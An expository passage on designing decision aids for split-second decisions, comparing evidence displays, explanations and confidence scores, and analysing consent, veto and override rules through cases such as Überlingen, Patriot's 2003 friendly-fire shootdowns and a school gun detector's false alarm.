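The aid's reliability matters most, and it has to be measured where people will use it, on the cases they will meet there. If the aid is right in nearly all of those cases, a recommendation will seldom do more harm than evidence alone. If the aid is often wrong, or nobody knows how often, evidence is safer, provided that people can compare that evidence with something the aid did not produce.

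Recommendations suit shorter decisions better, because people have less time to read evidence. With one or two seconds, a single instruction is probably the only output a person can use, and any evidence has to come earlier. With half a minute or more, it is reasonable to show the evidence as it arrives and add the recommendation once there is enough evidence to support it. No experiment has found the point at which adding evidence becomes worthwhile, which will also depend on how many readings a person must combine. Designers also can't assume that a recommendation will be faster, since checking took up the time that Zhang's pilots might have saved.

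Experts get more from evidence displays because they know which readings matter. Novices may not be able to use the evidence, which makes a recommendation more valuable to them but also more dangerous. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, lay people followed wrong AI suggestions more often than tutors did when both groups saw only the AI's label. The groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its suggestion in text alone, so expertise does not protect people against every form of wrong advice.

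If a wrong action can't be undone, L rises and the aid must be more reliable before a recommendation is justified. The same aid can recommend a reversible step, such as a radio warning, but show only evidence when the user must decide whether to shoot. If there is no time to try a reversible step first, showing only evidence can also lead to an irreversible error, because the missile may arrive while the user is still reading. The choice then depends on how often the aid is right and how quickly its user can read.

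## Explanations that can be used within seconds

A decision aid can explain its recommendation. A gun detector, for example, might highlight part of the camera picture, list the features that contributed most to its score, or add a sentence about why the object looks like a rifle. Designers hope explanations will help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but most can't do that when someone must decide within seconds, because using the explanation to check the advice takes longer than the person has, or as much work as deciding without any advice.

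### When checking is easier than deciding

Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way out, and it answers "yes". The person can check that answer only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the route, they can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this example to argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. The paper compares the maze to computer science problems in which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. The help can be one-sided, because if the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong but the maze may still have a way out.

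The effort needed to check an AI's answer matters as well as the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check its work by doing the reading task themselves or by studying the summary and the explanation. Vasconcelos, whose team ran a maze experiment like the one above, found it unsurprising that people simply accepted the AI's answer, because the two options were equally hard.

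An explanation for a split-second decision must let the person check the advice in less time than they have left and with less effort than deciding alone would take. People ordinarily read about four words a second, so a 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read, before they have compared it with anything.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. It did in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. Because Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were public, the pattern fits their theory but does not independently test it. The five successes also involved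 mazes and quiz or reading questions, whose answers a person can trace or look up, whereas it is harder to verify whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

A check must also be accurate enough for the aid in question. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, and suppose there are two possible answers and all errors cost the same. Checking reduces the number of errors when

share of wrong advice rejected ÷ share of right advice rejected > r ÷ (1 − r)

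For checking to be worthwhile, a person must be more than 9 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice if the aid is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports these rejection rates for non-experts who received quality scores from an AI. Without explanations, they rejected 65.8% of the wrong scores and 7.1% of the accurate ones, a ratio of about 9. With explanations, they rejected 79.1% and 4.8%, a ratio of about 16. At these ratios, checking is worthwhile for an aid that is right up to about 90% of the time without explanations, and up to about 94% with them.

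This is some of the better evidence for explanations, but it also shows that the task gets harder as aids improve. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the necessary ratio is ten times smaller, so even a mediocre check can be worthwhile before an irreversible act.

### Feature weights and past cases

Feature weights show how much each piece of input contributed to the AI's answer. For an aircraft, they might show that speed counted strongly towards "hostile" and altitude a little less. To check the answer, an officer needs to know whether the altitude reading is correct and what else could explain the speed, and the weights show neither. He would have to assess the same evidence himself and then judge the weights too, so the explanation adds to his work even when he has time to read it.

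Feature weights can also have two opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without feature weights. The feature weights made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with adopting fewer wrong recommendations. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it responsible, and these tendencies were associated with adopting more wrong recommendations. The experiment varied only whether people saw feature weights, so the links through trust and responsibility are correlations.

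A similar past case can be quicker to use, especially if it is a picture. London police officers compare a passer-by's face with a watchlist photograph, which is useful because it shows the person the system has supposedly found. A detector that retrieves the most similar gun from its training data gives weaker support, because a superficial resemblance to that gun may be why it mistook a bag of crisps for one.

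*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explanations that used feature weights, past cases or counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have changed the AI's answer). AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. A gain of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

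The type of explanation made no significant difference. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's theory, since the same type of explanation can let people check the advice in one task but not in another. Haag did not group the studies by whether people could verify the advice, so explanations could still help a lot in a few tasks even if the average effect is small.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the shortest explanation and the easiest to use in a hurry. Like a graded alarm, it shows how much weight the advice deserves, but it doesn't let anyone verify the advice. The score has to be calibrated, so that when the aid reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which people decided better when they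 saw an AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction.

People who see a low confidence score still have to act on it. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs, about ten seconds for each. Everyone saw the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels, from very low to very high. For each picture, people could accept the AI's answer or classify the picture themselves.

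Holstein and colleagues first calculated what a rational person would do. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. Accepting the advice is the better choice when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would pay a penny to avoid the effort of studying a picture. They then gain by accepting an AI's answers even if it is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. People can therefore overrely on an AI without misunderstanding it.

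One group in the experiment earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving a picture correctly on their own when the AI's confidence was low. The second group overrelied less and performed better. A third group could earn a fixed 3-pence bonus on every picture, and some of them became less accurate because they pursued it. The experiment shows that people with the same scores used them differently depending on what they stood to gain, but it doesn't measure the effect of the scores themselves, because all the groups saw them.

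In a decision about firing a missile, the stakes (γ + β) are so large that the effort term hardly matters. A captain is unlikely to skip a check because it is tiring, but he may skip it because he has no time or must deal with another emergency. Online experiments that pay people a few pence may therefore overstate how much effort contributes to overreliance in such decisions, and they provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure.

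### Highlights in a shooting simulator

A highlight can mark where an object is or which parts of an image influenced the AI. If the AI draws a box around a suspected gun, a guard can look there and judge the object for himself in a second or two. A heat map of the pixels that raised the AI's score is harder to use, because the guard also has to work out why those pixels mattered.

The US Army has tested location highlights in virtual reality. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers guarded an entry point while a figure in camouflage walked towards them. They had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot the figure or let it pass, and also report any civilian who appeared in a window. The figure had a yellow box around it, a soft yellow glow or no highlight. To imitate a real system's mistakes, the researchers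 also highlighted about a third of the civilians in the street.

The highlights had little effect on errors in identifying the figure, unsurprisingly, since they showed where to look but not whether the person was a friend. Soldiers with the box let the figure come closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres without a highlight. The glow caused no such delay, but soldiers liked it less.

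Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, then added an estimate of the threat above the box. It was either a bar that filled as an enemy became more likely or a row of ten dots. It changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers also introduced points and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first, which cut the average decision time from 15.7 seconds in the earlier experiment to 3.3 seconds.

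The results from 29 soldiers showed no clear sign that either display made them more accurate overall. The displays did change which mistakes the soldiers made about figures who started far away in a clearly friendly or clearly enemy uniform.

| Display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

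When soldiers saw only the box, they were cautious about calling a distant figure an enemy, and were usually right when they did. Adding either estimate removed this caution, and about a third or more of their "enemy" calls would have meant shooting a friend. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the aid when a target is hard to see.

The timing probably made this worse. The estimate was least accurate when the figure first appeared, which is when soldiers who decided in about three seconds used it. A designer could withhold the estimate until it is reliable enough to act on, though this would leave soldiers less time to use it. The percentages are rough because they come from small groups of trials. A programming error also prevented the researchers from analysing how long each display took to use.

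### A display built for naval officers

The US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) produced a more complete set of explanations in the 1990s. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a prototype with six modules for a ship's captain and his tactical action officer, who directs the fighting. The modules in the top half of the screen were for quick decisions about whether to shoot, and most of those in the bottom half were for closer analysis.

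The track summary gave the current speed, altitude, course and distance of a selected contact (an aircraft or ship), and the system's classification of it as "threat" or "non-threat". The track history showed how those readings had changed, the distance from which the contact could fire, and the range of the weapons on the user's own ship. The response manager showed the contact's current position on a distance scale, with the earliest and latest points at which each planned action would be effective.

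In the lower half, the comparison to normal values used coloured markers to show which readings fitted a threat, which did not and which were unknown. The basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against each possible conclusion, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. A priority list along the bottom showed which contacts needed attention and the latest alert for each.

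*Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995), which evaluated early designs, used a sample aircraft numbered 7013. Its alerts showed that the aircraft approached the ship's keep-out zone at 10:15, descended rapidly at 10:18, came within Exocet range at 10:20 and turned towards the ship at 10:21. Suppose the aircraft is also following an airliner route and has not answered the radio.

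The track history shows the descent as a falling line. On the older consoles, an officer had to remember the previous altitude and compare it with the new one, which is difficult under stress. An officer can read a line at a glance, and it would have shown that the Vincennes crew's reports of a descent were false. The response manager then shows which actions are still possible. If the aircraft is closing at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute) and warnings are useful between 30 and 14 miles, the crew has two minutes to give them.

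The basis for assessment takes longer. Under "threat" it might list the descent, the turn and the Exocet range as evidence for, and the airliner route as evidence against. To accept "threat", the officer has to assume that a hostile pilot is using the route as cover. To accept "non-threat", he has to assume that an airline pilot is descending to land and has not heard the warnings.

At 10:22, the ship detects a Cyrano IV, the radar of the F-1 fighter, which carries Exocet missiles. The officer can see this by moving the cursor over a marker in the comparison module, without calling the electronic warfare operator. He can still believe that the aircraft is an airliner, but only if he also assumes that the signal came from somewhere else, as the military code the Vincennes received may have. Even a correct identification wouldn't show what the pilot intends. The Stark's crew believed that the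 fighter would fly past, and a list of assumptions would at least have displayed that belief so that somebody could question it.

The track history and the response manager take little enough time and effort to be usable within seconds. Officers might be able to use the basis for assessment module if they have a minute or two, but not if they have ten seconds. It may also be the module they need least often. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers rely mostly on recognition, as Klein's fire officers do, and build an explanatory story when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. At least one of the officers Rummel interviewed preferred to do without the windows that offered hypotheses.

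Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of expert officers, who used their existing system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These gains are useful, but they come from comparing the whole prototype with no prototype, so they don't show that the explanations helped. Most errors in earlier TADMUS experiments were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures, and the response manager was there to remind officers of those steps. Its reminders could have increased defensive actions even if nobody read the basis for assessment. The display could also have increased defensive actions against real threats by making officers readier to act against everything, and none of the three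 results covers actions against harmless aircraft.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a similar idea, called *evaluative AI*, in which people look up evidence about the possible answers. The design did not improve decisions compared with other kinds of AI support or none, and people took significantly longer than those who received only a recommendation. The TADMUS system could present evidence in terms officers already understood because it worked from readings such as speed and altitude, whereas a neural network that labels a picture "rifle" has no such readings to display.

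### When written reasons do harm

Language models can now write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, but these reasons take time to read and seldom let people check the advice. They can also make people more likely to follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and three quarters also saw a written reason in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not significantly change how accurate people were.

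In exploratory results, the more persuasive reasons may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The text appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only when it was complete. The recorded times therefore leave out much of the time people spent reading, which matters when someone has only seconds to act.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the explanations being equally persuasive for good and bad advice.

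On average, the students gained about 3.3 points, so the explanations did more good than harm if all errors are equally bad. They would do net harm if errors that followed wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as bad as other errors. If the gain comes only from people agreeing more often with an adviser who is usually right, the explanations also weaken the human check that was the reason for having a person there.

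Clinicians may resist bad advice better than lay people. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that in an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. People often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones, which suggests they were not using the reasons to check anything.

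Written reasons can also affect one kind of error more than another. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some received an AI's recommendations, and some received recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, adding reasons to the recommendations made evaluators more likely to follow them, especially when the AI advised rejecting a proposal, but did not improve their decisions.

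Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version of the study, which reports that written reasons substantially increased wrong rejections, as judged by an independent expert panel. Evaluators made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects flawed advice. The researchers' account of their data has become less favourable to written reasons over time. In the 2025 conference version, both AI groups did better than people working alone, while in the later version only the group without written reasons did. An earlier draft was titled *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025).

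None of these people had to decide in seconds, and a hurried person may not read a written reason at all. But in light of the screening study, designers of threat detectors should test whether written reasons strengthen "threat" more than "harmless", or the reverse. This might happen if written reasons strengthen advice to reject a proposal more than advice to accept one. Either effect would be a hidden shift in the threshold, like the one Benk and Miller found.

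### Explanation before and after the event

Feature weights and heat maps are more useful before a decision aid goes into use and after an incident, when people have time to study them. Fok and Weld criticize only explanations of individual decisions, and accept that explanations of how a model works may help engineers find faults or predict whether it will work in new conditions. An engineer who looks at several hundred heat maps might discover that a gun detector responds to shiny packaging. A guard could learn this in training and would then need only a glance at the object when the alarm sounds.

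In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts should test and certify how well AI systems perform instead of trying to explain the systems' outputs afterwards. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which should depend on consistent performance and doesn't require understanding how the system works. People can use such information, as the West Point cadets did when they knew how much an adviser had been tested.

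Certification covers only the aid's record over many cases. A guard can't use it to tell whether a particular alert is a mistake, so he also needs information about that alert, such as the picture or a confidence score. Certification and this information work best together, because a guard who already knows what a score of 60% has meant at his school and which response it calls for doesn't have to interpret it during the emergency.

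A briefing before each shift can cover what has changed since training, such as which airliners and military aircraft are likely to be nearby that day. Officers can also decide in advance what they will do if an aircraft comes within a given distance without answering. This leaves them less to reason out at the time, although the rule can be wrong for a situation that nobody foresaw. Crews therefore also need practice with cases where the aid is wrong, or they may not learn when to doubt the rule.

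After an event, investigators need a record of what the sensors measured, what score and threshold the system used, what appeared on the screen at each moment and what the person did. This record can show that a warning did appear, but too late or where nobody was looking.

An explanation in such a log has to meet a different standard from one used during the event. Fok and Weld think that if an explanation lets a decision-maker check the AI's answer, whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant to that person. But an investigator who wants to know why the system failed needs a faithful account. Wright reports that a language model's written reason may not represent the process that produced the recommendation, so it is poor evidence for an investigation. The log should keep the reason if the person saw it, since it may have influenced them, but investigators should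 not treat it as a record of how the system worked.

There is less evidence on whether people decide better when explanations come at these other times. Haag's analysis doesn't cover this question because it excluded 19 articles in which people did not see the explanation during the task. An organisation could test it by explaining past errors to one group during training and giving another group an explanation with each alert, then comparing how often each group rejects right and wrong advice under the same time limit.

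## When a right to override helps

Good information helps only if the person can still change what happens. Organisations often promise this through a right to override the system. The right can take several forms, and it helps only if the person can use it in time and tends to cancel the system's mistakes more than its correct actions.

### Consent, veto and taking over by hand

A system can require a person's consent before it acts, or it can act unless the person vetoes it. Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, offers both options. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

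A person can also take over the job themselves, as when a driver takes the wheel from an automated car. This usually takes longest. An officer who vetoes a launch only has to press a button, but a driver has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and then steer through it.

### Fitting the time budget

To use an override, a person has to notice the alert, understand it, decide and act, and the system then needs time to respond. The override works only if

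t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_system ≤ T

Under consent, T is the whole time budget, which ends at the last moment when the action still helps. Under veto, T ends when it is too late to stop the system, which may be much sooner.

Suppose a ship has 8 seconds to fire at an approaching object. The officer takes 1.5 seconds to notice the alert, 3 to understand it, 1.5 to decide and 0.5 to press a button. The launcher takes another second to respond. That adds up to 7.5 seconds, so consent works with half a second to spare. A veto also works if the system waits to fire until the 8 seconds are nearly over. But the designer may want it to fire after 5 seconds, to leave time for a second missile. The officer's veto would then take effect 2.5 seconds after launch.

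If the officer does nothing, the outcome depends on the form of override:

| | The object is a missile | The object is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The ship doesn't fire, and the missile hits it | The ship doesn't fire, and the airliner flies on |
| Veto | The ship fires and may stop the missile | The ship shoots down the airliner |

An officer who responds too late gets the same outcome as one who does nothing. This can happen often even when the average response is within the time budget. If the officer's total time follows a bell curve with a mean of 7.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, it exceeds an 8-second budget about 37% of the time. With a 10-second budget, that falls to about 5%. A drill that records only the average response time would not show this difference.

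### When cancelling does more good than harm

A person with enough time can still make things worse by cancelling correct actions. Let p be the share of alerts that are correct, k_F the share of false alerts the person cancels and k_T the share of true alerts they cancel. The earlier rule for checking advice assumed that all errors cost the same. With separate costs, a veto is worth having when

k_F × (1 − p) × C_FP > k_T × p × C_FN

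Suppose a system acts on 1,000 alerts, 900 of them correct, and its operator cancels 60% of the false alerts and 5% of the correct ones. The operator prevents 60 wrongful actions and lets 45 real threats through. If both errors are equally bad, the veto reduces total harm by the equivalent of 15 wrongful actions. If a missed threat is twice as bad as a wrongful action, the veto increases total harm by the equivalent of 30 wrongful actions.

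The next table keeps the same operator but changes the system's accuracy.

| Alerts that are correct | False alerts cancelled per 1,000 alerts | True alerts cancelled per 1,000 alerts | The veto pays if a wrongful action is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 25 | one twelfth of a missed threat |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | three quarters of a missed threat |
| 99% | 6 | about 50 | about eight missed threats |

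This operator is twelve times as likely to cancel a false alert as a true one, which is good judgment by the standards of most experiments. But if the system is right 99% of the time, the operator's overrides do more harm than good unless wrongful actions have very serious consequences. The people who overruled an accurate face-matching aid had the same problem, and so scored below the aid alone.

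The two conditions together show which default to choose. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts are correct and the operator is too late for 37% of alerts, whether true or false. The operator then misses 333 real threats and 37 false alerts. Under consent, the system fails to act on those 333 threats, while under veto it acts wrongly on the 37 false alerts. Consent is therefore the better default only if a wrongful action is more than nine times as bad as a missed threat. This is the same threshold that the earlier rule for acting gives when there is no operator.

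### Airliners on a collision course

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft about once a second. When two aircraft get dangerously close, TCAS first warns both crews of traffic and then gives each a command. The two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". At cruising altitude, the command comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, and the designers assumed pilots would start to respond within 5 seconds. In most aircraft, following the command requires a form of consent, because a pilot has to move the controls.

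On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

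The Tupolev's crew had enough time to follow the TCAS command, but the controller had given them a conflicting one, and they had no clear rule for choosing between the two. German investigators found that the international and national rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller also had worse information than TCAS, since he didn't know which commands either crew had received from it. He gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong direction for the other aircraft.

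Overriding TCAS is unusually dangerous because if one crew disobeys, the other crew's correct response can bring the aircraft together. In the value condition, C_FN is enormous, and pilots have little chance of cancelling only the false commands, especially at night. Obeying a needless command usually means only a short climb or descent.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization explicitly required pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots may depart from the command if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take priority. The rule therefore removes the override that failed at Überlingen but keeps one for dangers that TCAS can't detect.

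TCAS remains the standard system on large airliners. Since December 2015, European rules have required version 7.1, which is better at reversing a command when the other aircraft isn't complying. Standards for a successor, ACAS X, have existed since 2018. TCAS still gives no climb or descend commands close to the ground, where they could cause a crash. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the airliner's crew had received only a traffic warning about 20 seconds earlier, which left the crew to find the helicopter and choose a manoeuvre themselves.

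### A fighter that pulls itself up

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness can neither approve a manoeuvre nor take over. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 therefore acts without approval, though a conscious pilot can override it. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

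The system waits until the last moment when it can still save the aircraft. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so if the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Waiting makes false activations rare and leaves pilots free to fly low on purpose. Pilots have little time to veto the manoeuvre once it begins, but they could have prevented it by changing course at any point during the dive.

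In 2016, a trainee pilot blacked out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed. His instructor repeatedly shouted at him over the radio to recover, but an automatic system pulled the aircraft up before he regained control. An alarm, or a system that needed his consent, would have been useless while he could not respond.

The value condition also favours a veto here. A needless pull-up is a nuisance and can be dangerous in combat, but a missed one usually kills the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014 and to F-35s in 2019, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Those successes don't transfer easily to weapons. The F-16 system protects its own aircraft from a mountain whose position it knows, and its mistakes seldom harm anyone, whereas a missile battery has to infer what an object is.

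### Drivers who don't respond

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane by themselves while the driver does something else. When the system approaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and it must make the signal more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a safe stop, braking gently with its hazard lights on. The stop can't begin until 10 seconds after the first signal, unless there is a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

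Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not for all. In a 2017 simulator experiment with 26 drivers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been reading took longer. A driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the traffic, so the slowest drivers may need more time than these figures show.

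The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to stop if the driver is late. This default is much safer than either default in missile defence, though a stopped car on a motorway is still a hazard. At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, a car covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which it covers about 360 metres. Stopping is more dangerous at that speed because following traffic may be fast too.

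Drivers can take over without being asked, by steering, braking or accelerating. The regulation requires protection against accidental takeovers, so a light knock on the wheel should not switch the system off. The regulation remains in force, and Mercedes-Benz began selling the first car approved under it in Germany in 2022. Some countries' laws also protect drivers from prosecution for how the car behaves while driving itself.

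### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot operators had the right to override the system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it still destroyed two friendly aircraft. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down. Both crew members died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

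The Tornado case fits the time condition. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been fatal if the object had been the missile shown on their screen.

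The crew had little information they could use to question the label. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters and only a limited picture of nearby air traffic.

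They did check whether the aircraft replied to an identification signal. It didn't, probably because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the pilots. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The lack of a reply therefore seemed to confirm the label.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, this required a person's consent to fire in a system that would otherwise fire unless someone vetoed it.

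On the night the F/A-18 was lost, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, Hawley writes, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired before he had decided to engage. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence writes that the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, which sounds more like a mode in which the crew must approve each shot. A crew trained to trust the system's label is likely to approve the shot in that mode and to let it go ahead in automatic mode, so the difference matters less than it might seem. Approving AI-nominated targets one after another can become a formality in the same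 way.

The Army did not originally plan to use automatic mode this way. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could be confused with targets. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode. The Army changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but he says his warning had no effect.

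The value condition helps explain why a veto alone was not enough. Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion, including the two friendly aircraft. If the other nine targets were real threats and both errors are equally bad, operators had to be more than 4.5 times as likely to cancel a false engagement as a correct one for the veto to help (9 ÷ 2). People who see only the system's label cannot reach that ratio. The figure is rough because it rests on 11 cases, but it shows that operators needed better evidence as well as a veto.

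Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time after nearly 24 hours of boredom. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he also worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation". *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys systems and develops software. Both explanations fit the Tornado case, because the crew trusted a label that the software had assigned using overly broad criteria.

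Patriot is still the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Friendly fire also remains a problem in the war with Iran. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members survived, as Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Patriot probably wasn't at fault. The Wall Street Journal found that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*.

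### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The failure at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, happened even though school staff corrected the system's mistake within two minutes. The school district uses software from Omnilert to search images from thousands of cameras for guns. Omnilert's staff check possible guns before sending an alert. The district's safety team then either validates the alert and notifies the police, or cancels it. Principals also receive alerts, but only to keep them informed. In theory, this is consent, because the police should not come until the safety team approves.

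On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The software flagged a possible gun, with 90% confidence according to a later lawsuit. An Omnilert reviewer also thought the image looked like a gun and forwarded it, as The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports.

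The following times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the lawsuit as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
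| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

At least six police cars came, according to the lawsuit. Officers, many with guns drawn, made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun, and one officer told the students that "AI is not the best."

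Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner described the findings in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had contacted the police and learned they had cleared the school grounds.

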